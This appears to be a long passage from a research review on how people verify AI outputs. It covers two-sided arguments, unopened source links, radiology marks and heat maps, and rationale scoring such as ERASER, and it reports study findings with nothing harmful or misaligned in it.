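### Arguments for both sides

Showing people arguments on both sides made them stricter but no more discerning. To counter the leniency that a one-sided argument may cause, Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each claim was true and also why it was false. The catch rate rose from 35 to 56 percent, but accuracy on the claims ChatGPT would have got right fell from 87 to 73 percent, and sensitivity did not change (last row of the table).

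A language model can write a persuasive case for a false claim. One claim in the experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, when he actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank when explaining why the claim was false, but when explaining why it was true, it asserted that he was third and cited Wikipedia, and some people believed it. Readers didn't have the source in front of them, so they had to judge which side sounded better, and they said they decided this way in about 42 percent of cases.

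In the DeepMind experiment, the group that saw two opposing outputs scored 64.9 percent, slightly but not significantly below people with no help. Two-sided help didn't raise their accuracy when the assistant was right or lower it when the assistant was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored this help because it was twice as long as any other display. They also had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

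Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that the AI they were checking was usually but not always correct. In the first of their two experiments, arguments for both answers raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. None of the methods they tested had an overall advantage.

Giving people a choice of answers doesn't stop the AI's conclusion from influencing them either. Rishub Jain, the first author of the DeepMind paper, later led two projects that tested this. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right, but by only 5.3 points (not significant) when it was wrong. They call this overreliance, but it doesn't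 meet the test used in the DeepMind paper, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help.

The second project found that help made people less accurate when the model was wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including records of AI agents planning unsafe actions and conversations in which an AI might be lying. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, with a rationale for each and no sign of which one the model preferred. The majority vote of these raters was right on 20.6 percent of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent for raters without help. When the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people seldom picked the right one, doing so 11 percent of the time on the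 questions about lying.

In a second kind of help, the model split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. With this help, the figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On some tasks the model had filled in nearly everything, which left people to approve its work. Shi and colleagues warn that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. Based on the DeepMind result, they suggest evidence without a verdict as a promising starting point, but they did not test it.

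### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a general version of the same idea, called evaluative AI. The software presents evidence for and against each possible answer but recommends none, leaving the decision to the person. The evidence doesn't have to be written as an argument, as it was in ChatGPT's two-sided explanations.

Three experiments have compared this approach with conventional advice, with mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports higher accuracy and less overreliance than with recommendations, but slightly more rejection of good advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested the approach on people reporting illegal online content, who had to pick the legal provision it broke. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell less than that of people given a conventional AI explanation. When the AI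 was right, they were slower than that group and less accurate (82.0 percent against 86.7). Accuracy fell most when the AI's mistake was close to the right provision, which is what one would expect if people catch errors by noticing that something doesn't fit.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants saw evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it. The raters given DeepMind's quotes or Si's paragraphs saw the evidence from the start. Many real tools show evidence only after a click, as did the evidence boxes in *Show me the evidence*. In such tools, withholding the verdict can help only the people who click.

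## Whether reviewers open and read the evidence

If the engineer approves the "yes" without looking at page 61, it makes no difference how well the software chose the sentence. A group's catch rate is an average over the cases where people look at the evidence and the cases where they don't:

H = qH₁ + (1 − q)H₀,

where q is the share of wrong answers for which the reviewer opens the evidence, H₁ is the catch rate in those cases and H₀ is the catch rate in the rest. Suppose better evidence raises H₁ from 60 to 80 percent. If reviewers open it one time in ten, the overall catch rate rises by only two points.

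### Links in search results

People almost never follow the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 percent. They clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

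The 1 percent is probably a slight undercount. Pew repeated the searches in April to find out which links each summary contained, so it missed links that had since disappeared, and it recorded only the first three links in each summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, add that a phone may show no sources until the user taps a button. In the same data, they found that people clicked less on pages with a summary after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they caution that browsing records can't establish that the summaries were the cause.

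Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s site in autumn 2024. All of them saw ordinary results, and a randomly chosen group also saw an AI answer above those results that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, and the share that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14.

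That is far more than on Google, perhaps because the links led to more articles on a site these readers had already chosen. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click because they want more detail, rather than to check the answer. No one in these studies had a duty to check, and someone who looks up a film's running time loses little if the answer is wrong.

### People who have to judge the answer

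Even people asked to judge an answer open few of its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine chatbots' answers. The students used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22 percent and clicking about 12 percent. They hovered with every chatbot more than they clicked, and were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

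In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's decisions. They published their analysis plan in advance and gave each of 308 people eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with three web links, some with both and some with neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

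| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers caught (H) | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ (derived) | about −0.33 | about −0.17 | about 0.15 | about 0.10 |
| Criterion c (derived; lower is stricter) | about 0.61 | about 0.86 | about 0.55 | about 0.79 |
| Answers with at least one link opened | – | – | 28% | 22–25% |

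The catch rates are very low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones, which is why d′ is negative in two columns. Explanations led people to accept more of both the right and wrong answers. Links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones and barely changed how strict they were.

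Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points but lowered the share of wrong answers that people caught by 8.7 points. At these rates, people would be more accurate overall with both links and an explanation than with links alone if the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Those 45 people account for 57 percent of the cases in which anyone looked at a source.

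### A benefit without a click

Links apparently helped even when people didn't open them. Without links, people caught 19.5 percent of Theta's errors. When links were provided, they caught 37.0 percent if they opened at least one and 24.2 percent if they opened none. People opened a link for only a quarter of the wrong answers, so if links had helped only in those cases, the catch rate would have risen to about 24 percent. It rose to 27 percent, so a little under half of the gain seems to have come from cases where nobody opened a link.

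Kim and colleagues suggest that the presence of sources may prompt slower, more careful thought. The timings provide little support for this, since when people did not open the links, they spent 1.08 minutes per question, hardly longer than the average of about 1.02 minutes when answers had no links.

*Show me the evidence* offers another explanation, that the credibility of the linked sites produced the effect. But credibility alone should make wrong answers more persuasive too, as earlier research by Ding and colleagues on citations and trust would predict. Credibility could lower acceptance of wrong answers only if something visible in the link, such as a page title, hinted at the right answer.

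People who opened a link and found a mistake might also have become warier on later questions. This can't explain much, because 83 percent of the cases with unopened links came from people who never opened any.

The benefit may also be smaller than it appears. The gap between 19.5 and 24.2 percent is slightly less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. People also chose when to click. If they tended to skip the links when they already had a good idea of the answer, they would have done better than average in those cases even without the links.

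### What a click achieves

After opening at least one source, people still accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers. If everyone had opened a source every time and done as well as those who did, the share of wrong answers caught would have risen only from 27 to 37 percent. The links led to whole web pages, where people still had to find the relevant passage and work out what it implied. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) similarly notes that citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM give access to a source but leave the user to decide whether it supports the statement.

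Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which people could notice without clicking anything. For the question about Brazil, Theta's wrong explanation answered yes but gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. People caught 30.3 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 16.7 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, the particular questions may have affected this difference.

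People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source. They took 2.11 minutes, about a minute more than when they didn't, and were right 60.1 percent of the time instead of 49.2. If opening the source caused that improvement, each additional correct decision took about nine and a half minutes of extra work. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, it would take nearly 14 minutes. That much time is well spent on a decision about a bridge but not on a trivia question, so many of the people who left the links closed may have made a sensible choice.

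Professional checkers face the same trade-off. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers of academic papers about checking citations. Of these, 88 percent said lack of time was an obstacle, and 47 percent said the checks took substantial mental effort.

People check more when they have a reason to. In an earlier round of sessions, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT over video calls, and the participants clicked on sources at a rate of 64 percent. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until they found the error through the sources. An expression of doubt from the AI may have a similar effect to being observed. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation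 Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a pilot with only six participants, who opened the source 70 percent of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30 percent when it didn't.

### Evidence in the same window

People opened far more evidence when it was one click away in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two closed boxes, each containing a short excerpt from a source. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An excerpt showed that the claim was based on a quotation taken out of context, which originally referred only to badly placed windmills.

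Of the 208 people, 64 percent opened both boxes for every claim, and only three never opened any. Convenience probably explains much of this, but the instructions also encouraged checking. The instructions were to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims and to assume that the excerpts were reasonably reliable. After each claim, people had to say which information they had used, and "evidence" was one of the options.

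Written explanations made people less likely to open the evidence. Among people who saw only the verdict and certainty score, 83 percent opened every excerpt, compared with 57 percent of those who also read an explanation of the verdict and 55 percent of those who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong predictions (36, 39 and 32 percent respectively). The explanations quoted or summarised key parts of the excerpts, so some readers may not have needed to open them. However, with about 70 people per group and four wrong predictions each, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

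Overall, people used the AI's prediction 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. The alternative to "use AI prediction" was "do more research", not "the AI is wrong", and a person could choose it just because the excerpts left the matter open. The second figure therefore doesn't show that people caught 64 percent of the AI's wrong predictions. The experimenters first asked whether each claim was true or false, but in early trials people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the experimenters changed the question to draw attention back to its prediction.

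Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't measure how much the evidence itself improved decisions. A further analysis in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, comes closest. People agreed with the AI in 50 percent of the cases where they said they had used the evidence and 64 percent of those where they had not. The analysis doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones, so people may have caught more errors when they used the evidence, or they may only have been stricter. People who trusted the AI less also tended to use the evidence more, so their distrust may have come before they used it.

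### A link, a preview or a quote

A link gives the reviewer the whole source, including the condition on page 74, but most people won't open the link. A preview shows part of the source when the reviewer hovers over a citation. An embedded quote is on the screen from the start, so the reviewer doesn't have to open anything.

Previews fit into other work better than links do. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared hover cards, a sidebar, a footer list and a collapsible list as ways of showing citations in a chatbot while people wrote. People seldom clicked through to the full text with any of them. But with hover cards, they kept using the evidence as the task went on, and about 39 percent of the time they went straight from a citation back to writing. Having to find citations in the footers of earlier messages seems to have discouraged people. Some of the academic reviewers in the survey on citation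 checking also asked for previews, in the form of a pop-up card or sidebar with information about the cited source.

Embedded quotes let reviewers see evidence without opening the source, which most people don't do, but they leave out the rest of the source. A link beside the quote can help, since quotes seem to have prompted raters in the DeepMind experiment to open the linked pages. For the bridge report, a sensible design would show the sentence from page 61 beside the answer, with a few lines of context and a link to that place in the file.

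Reviewers' use of quotes is harder to measure than their use of links because there is no click to count. A log can record that the quote was on a reviewer's screen for a minute, but not that the reviewer read it. Experimenters can test whether reviewers read the quote by tracking their eyes or by planting errors that the quote would expose. To estimate how many errors reviewers will miss in an office, experimenters should also count the people who never open the evidence, whom Irons and colleagues left out.

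## When marks on medical images are wrong

A radiologist sees a box on an X-ray without clicking on anything, so unopened evidence is rarely a problem with images. How the radiologist reacts when the box is wrong or absent matters more.

Suppose a patient has a small tumour near the top of the left lung. The AI can fail by drawing no box (a missing mark), by boxing a harmless shadow in the right lung instead (a miscue), or by boxing the tumour but calling it pneumonia. If the patient is healthy and the AI boxes the shadow, that is a false mark. To catch a false mark, the reader only has to recognise that the shadow is harmless. To catch a missing mark, the reader has to search the whole image, and to catch a miscue, the reader has to do both. When the AI calls the tumour pneumonia, the reader has to reinterpret a finding that is already boxed.

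False marks are by far the most common failure where disease is rare. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI that looks for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. The AI detects 91.2 percent of aneurysms and wrongly flags 16.5 percent of healthy people. If 2 percent of people have an aneurysm, 1,000 scans will produce about 162 false alarms and only two misses. The two misses may still matter more, because a burst aneurysm can kill.

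### Cancers without a mark

The classic evidence on missing marks comes from *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). A British trial had found that R2 ImageChecker, a commercial mammogram aid of the early 2000s, neither helped nor harmed readers on average. Alberdi and colleagues studied what readers did when the aid failed. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the aid had marked only 10 correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the aid's marks and called back 52 percent of the women with cancer for further tests. Because this rate was so low, Alberdi and colleagues had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the aid, and these readers called back 68 percent.

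| Correct decisions | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The unmarked cancers were hard for all readers to detect, but readers with the aid called back fewer than half as many of them as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers called back 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54 percent without it.

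Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Readers with the aid also called back fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That nine-point gap was not statistically significant, but it may mean that this group was more reluctant to call anyone back. If so, miscues added little harm (a 13-point gap), while missing marks added a lot (25 points).

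The unmarked cases also suggest that readers were less willing to call women back when they used the aid. With it, they called back 6 percent of the healthy women whose films had no mark, compared with 12 percent without it. With cancer as the signal, d′ on unmarked cases was about 1.1 without the aid and 0.75 with it, and the criterion c was about 0.6 without the aid and 1.2 with it. The change in criterion alone would lower the share of unmarked cancers called back from 46 to about 26 percent, which is most of the fall to 21 percent.

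Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly, while others noticed something suspicious but took the lack of a mark as reassurance. The second habit would explain the change in criterion, and it was reasonable given the readers' experience. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

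The absence of a mark is more reassuring when the AI is more accurate. ImageChecker put about two marks on each case and left about 30 percent of normal cases unmarked. If it missed 10 percent of cancers, an unmarked case was about a third as likely as an average one to be cancer. At the accuracy Kim and colleagues cite for aneurysm software, an unmarked scan is about a tenth as likely as an average one to show an aneurysm. Readers then have more reason to relax, and may give less scrutiny to the few targets the AI misses. Taib and colleagues' 2026 experiment on cancers missed by AI showed that the problem did not end with the older aids.

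Other experiments give stronger evidence than this one that misplaced marks make people miss things. *The message matters* summarises earlier research in which people missed more cancers when the mark was elsewhere on the mammogram than when they had no aid. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, airport screeners found fewer knives when a red frame surrounded something else.

### Wrong results with and without a box

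A missing mark implies that the image is normal. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, studied the AI's verdict separately from the box that marks a finding. Their radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart between 2020 and 2022. They decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan for each patient.

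The experimenters chose the fake AI's results and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". In the three sessions with AI, the radiologists saw the result on the screen and heard it read aloud. They were told either that the hospital would keep the result in the patient's file or that the hospital would delete it. In one of these sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious region whenever the result was "abnormal".

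| | Missed cancers, where the AI result was wrongly "normal" | Unnecessary follow-up, where it was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost always found the four cancers when they had no AI, but missed them up to a third of the time after the AI called them normal. Marks cannot have caused those errors, because two of the three AI sessions had none. This supports the earlier evidence that a verdict can do harm without any pointer.

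With boxes, the share of cancers that radiologists missed fell from 33.0 to 20.7 percent (p = 0.04), even though the four cancers themselves had no box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved effort on images the AI called abnormal, leaving radiologists more attention to search the others carefully. This explanation fits the hopeful view of pointers, that time or effort saved in one place allows better checks elsewhere. Boxes also helped radiologists recognise more cancers when the AI was right.

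The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. Bernstein and colleagues analysed data from five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had seen through the cover story. Each radiologist judged four cancers, making 20 decisions per session in total, so the improvement amounts to two or three decisions. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. They may have remembered some of them, though the sessions were nearly four months apart on average. The experimenters recorded follow-up decisions and confidence but not reading times or eye movements, which might have shown whether the radiologists searched the unboxed images more carefully.

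For false alarms, the fall from 86.0 to 80.5 percent with boxes was not significant. Without AI, radiologists already found the eight healthy X-rays suspicious enough to recommend follow-up about half the time. Drawing a box around a doubtful shadow doesn't resolve the doubt, which would take a CT scan.

### A plausible place and a wrong diagnosis

In 2022, 220 American doctors, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some doctors saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own for comparison, with no location marked.

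| | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Both groups did very badly when the advice was wrong, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Every X-ray appeared with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so the images cannot explain the low figures. When a patient had a collapsed lung and the AI called it pneumonia, only four of the 19 doctors who were shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis.

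Boxes helped most with a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. When the AI's advice was right, 64 percent of doctors diagnosed the break correctly with a box, compared with 46 percent with a comparison image. At the overall rates, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses than comparison images whenever the AI was right more than about 25 percent of the time. But doctors with boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. No group saw the diagnosis alone, so the experiment can't show whether adding boxes made wrong advice more persuasive.

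Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include such a group. They gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, showing the AI's diagnosis either alone or with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI, a research model, was right on 70 percent of the cases. Three radiologists had separately rated how medically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. An explanation could therefore be rated highly even when the diagnosis was wrong, for example if a heat map highlighted a real abnormality that the AI had misinterpreted.

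Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percent when their quality didn't match the correctness of the diagnosis. A relatively good map made a wrong diagnosis look credible, and a poor map made people doubt a right one. When the diagnosis was wrong, a poor map could help people notice the error. Placing marks more accurately without improving the diagnosis can therefore make errors harder to catch. Developers will miss this problem if they rate heat maps only by whether they cover the right part of the image.

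When the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percent less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map. Yet they liked written explanations best and thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate, although its accuracy was the same. Heat maps didn't save time. People took 39.6 seconds per image with them and 36.0 seconds with the diagnosis alone.

Other results on heat maps conflict. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors were about equally accurate on cases that the AI got wrong whether they had a heat map, the AI's diagnosis alone or no AI. Those cases may have been harder. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heat maps led to the most false diagnoses of all the displays tested, and a box with a written report did best. But each physician saw only one right and one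 wrong AI diagnosis per display, so a single difficult image could have changed the ranking.

### Heat maps from a biased model

A heat map might at least expose an AI that reaches its diagnosis for a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73 percent of the time.

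The researchers built some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In a survey that ran from April 2022 to January 2023, 226 of the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people but is not evidence of pneumonia.

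| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9.0 points (derived) |

Healthcare Dive reports that the 2.3-point recovery with heat maps was not significant, and that nearly 67 percent of the clinicians did not know AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who sees colour over the bones has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. One who doesn't know that models take such shortcuts may see only that the AI analysed the X-ray.

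The result is evidence against the idea that heat maps let clinicians detect faulty reasoning. It doesn't support the stronger claim that heat maps make wrong advice more convincing, because the clinicians did no worse with the biased model's heat maps than with its predictions alone. Fok and Weld distinguish between explaining an answer and verifying it. Here, the heat map correctly showed what the model had used, but it could not confirm the diagnosis.

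### Many false boxes and a shorter reading

Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, found that an AI sped readers up even though it was usually wrong when it drew a box. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that takes around 50,000 pictures on its way through the gut. Doctors then look through the video for bleeding, ulcers and other lesions.

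The AI was SEE-AI, an open-source detector trained on videos recorded between 2014 and 2021. Miyazono and colleagues set its threshold low so that it would miss few lesions. On 249 videos it drew 365,959 boxes, of which 63.4 percent surrounded no confirmed lesion. Mean reading time still fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, not counting roughly one hour of computer processing per video, and the share of lesions found rose from 86.4 to 98.8 percent. In the 131 patients with suspected bleeding in the small bowel, readers found 98.2 percent of the lesions that might bleed, up from 82.8 percent.

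The readers had about 930 false boxes per video, more than one for every second of reading, so they can't have considered each one separately. But the same object appears in many consecutive frames, and each confirmed lesion had about 86 boxes on average. If false boxes came in runs of the same length, a reader would have had only about 11 harmless objects to dismiss per video. The true number is probably higher, since false detections may flicker on and off, but the share of boxes that were false, 63.4 percent, is still a misleading guide to the work they caused.

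The study's design makes the gains less certain than they look. Only two doctors did the main readings, and both co-wrote the paper and timed themselves. One doctor read each video with boxes and the other read it without them. They swapped roles halfway through the videos, so any difference in their general speed should mostly cancel out. But both knew when they had the AI's help, and results from two people can't show how other doctors would perform.

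A more serious problem is that both detection rates are too high, because the total leaves out lesions that both doctors missed. Miyazono and colleagues counted a lesion only if it was found in at least one of the two readings, with a third doctor settling disagreements. The analysis also treats lesions as independent, although one patient may have dozens. Even their "per-patient" rates count each type of lesion separately, giving a total of 468 from 249 patients.

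The doctors were supposed to watch the whole video, whether or not boxes appeared. Yet in this experiment, doctors using the AI recorded no lesion that it had not boxed. In unaided readings, doctors found 18 lesions that were missed in the assisted readings, many of them near bubbles or debris or only partly in view. Detection rose with the AI because it boxed almost every lesion and the doctors were good at discarding its mistakes.

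### The cost of dismissing a false mark

Experienced doctors can discard many false marks at a glance. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which tested software for detecting brain bleeds, describes false alarms as often easy to dismiss, but this is a comment on sample images, not a measurement. Readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues also coped well with false marks on normal mammograms, perhaps because the old computer aid marked so many films that a mark meant little.

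The false marks in an aneurysm experiment were harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without mdbrain, a commercial program. Ten of the scans, made between 2021 and 2023, had at least one false mark. Each false mark was on a normal feature that resembles an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery or a slight widening where a branch begins.

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
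|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely marked sites rated certainly normal, without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Same sites rated certainly normal, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Seconds per scan, without AI | 228 | 157 | 154 |
| Seconds per scan, with AI | 164 | 126 | 118 |

With the false marks, the least experienced radiologists recommended MRI follow-up 21 times instead of nine. They saved the most reading time, but the extra scans could easily take up more of the hospital's time than that. But the correct marks raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 percent. The most experienced readers became faster with no significant change in their judgment of the false marks.

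Experience gives less protection against a wrong overall assessment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a supposed AI suggested a category on the standard scale for mammograms. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but recognising a harmless artery inside a box may be easier than overruling a judgment about a whole mammogram.

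In a hospital, a false mark can also make extra work for a doctor who recognises it at once. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble. One of them added that the doctors who order the scans also become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to explain why. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists recommended slightly fewer unnecessary follow-ups when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (80.5 percent) than when they believed it would be kept (86.0 percent; p = 0.03). The difference is about two decisions out of 40, but it fits the two radiologists' fear of legal trouble.

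## When quoted or cited text is wrong or incomplete

A language model can make up a quotation, whereas a box on an X-ray marks part of the real image, even if it marks the wrong part. A genuine quotation can also mislead a reviewer if the rest of the source changes its meaning.

### Four ways a passage can fail

Suppose the engineer sees the AI's "yes" about the bearings beside a sentence attributed to page 61. The sentence may be invented, with nothing like it on page 61. It may be unsupportive, because it recommends inspecting the bearings rather than replacing them. It may be selective, because it omits a condition that page 74 places on the replacement. Or it may be genuine and settle the question but be unused, because the model answered "yes" on the basis that reports on old bridges usually recommend new bearings, and found the sentence afterward.

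| Kind of passage | Can a reviewer tell from the passage alone? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Not if it sounds plausible | Searching the source for the exact words |
| Unsupportive | Yes | Comparing the passage with the answer |
| Selective | Rarely | Reading the rest of the source |
| Unused | No | Changing the source and running the model again |

A program can instantly search a file for an exact quotation, so reviewers shouldn't have to look for invented ones. Selective quotations are harder for both people and programs to detect. A reviewer may notice that a quotation starts mid-sentence, but the sentence on page 61 is complete and has no "however" that would lead a reviewer to page 74. Readers who know they have only extracts may become suspicious of everything, as seems to have happened when Irons and colleagues asked people to check answers that combined several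 passages.

A passage can be free of all four faults and still come from a poor source. For example, the sentence on page 61 could come from a draft that the consultants later withdrew. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that readers also need to know a source's date, study design and population.

### Scoring a rationale

Researchers test whether a model used a passage by deleting text and seeing how the model's output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this test into two standard scores. The benchmark combines seven collections of texts, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people had marked the evidence for each answer.

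Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer after reading the whole text x, and let r be the rationale, the part put forward as grounds for the answer. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the rationale is removed, so a high value means the rationale mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when the model is given only the rationale, so despite the name, a low value means the rationale was enough.

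In an invented example, a model reads the bridge report and gives "yes" a probability of 0.90.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.90 |
| Report without the sentence on page 61 | 0.84 |
| Only the sentence on page 61 | 0.88 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, which is excellent. But comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, so removing the sentence hardly changed the model's output. Perhaps a summary on page 3 repeats the recommendation. A researcher could test this by deleting both passages. If the probability then fell to 0.15, the two together would have a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and the highlight on page 61 would correctly show part of the basis for the model's judgment, but not all of it. If the probability stayed near 0.84, the model would be relying on something else, such as the age of the bridge.

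The scores measure how the model used the text, not whether its answer is right. Suppose the probability of "yes" fell to 0.10 without page 61 and stayed at 0.90 with page 61 alone. The rationale would then score 0.80 for comprehensiveness and zero for sufficiency. Both are close to perfect, even though the model did not take into account the condition on page 74 and got the answer wrong. A comprehensive rationale covers the text the model relied on, which may be much less than the engineer needs.

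Sufficiency can also be negative. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 on the whole report and 0.95 on the highlighted sentence alone, the score would be −0.35. Something in the unmarked text must have lowered the model's confidence, and the engineer would want to see it. A tool could use negative scores to warn that a highlighted passage may be selective, though the model can also give odd probabilities for fragments because it rarely sees them.

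### Rationales that look right

DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well a model's highlights matched the words people had marked. The highlights that matched best were often not the ones that affected the model most.

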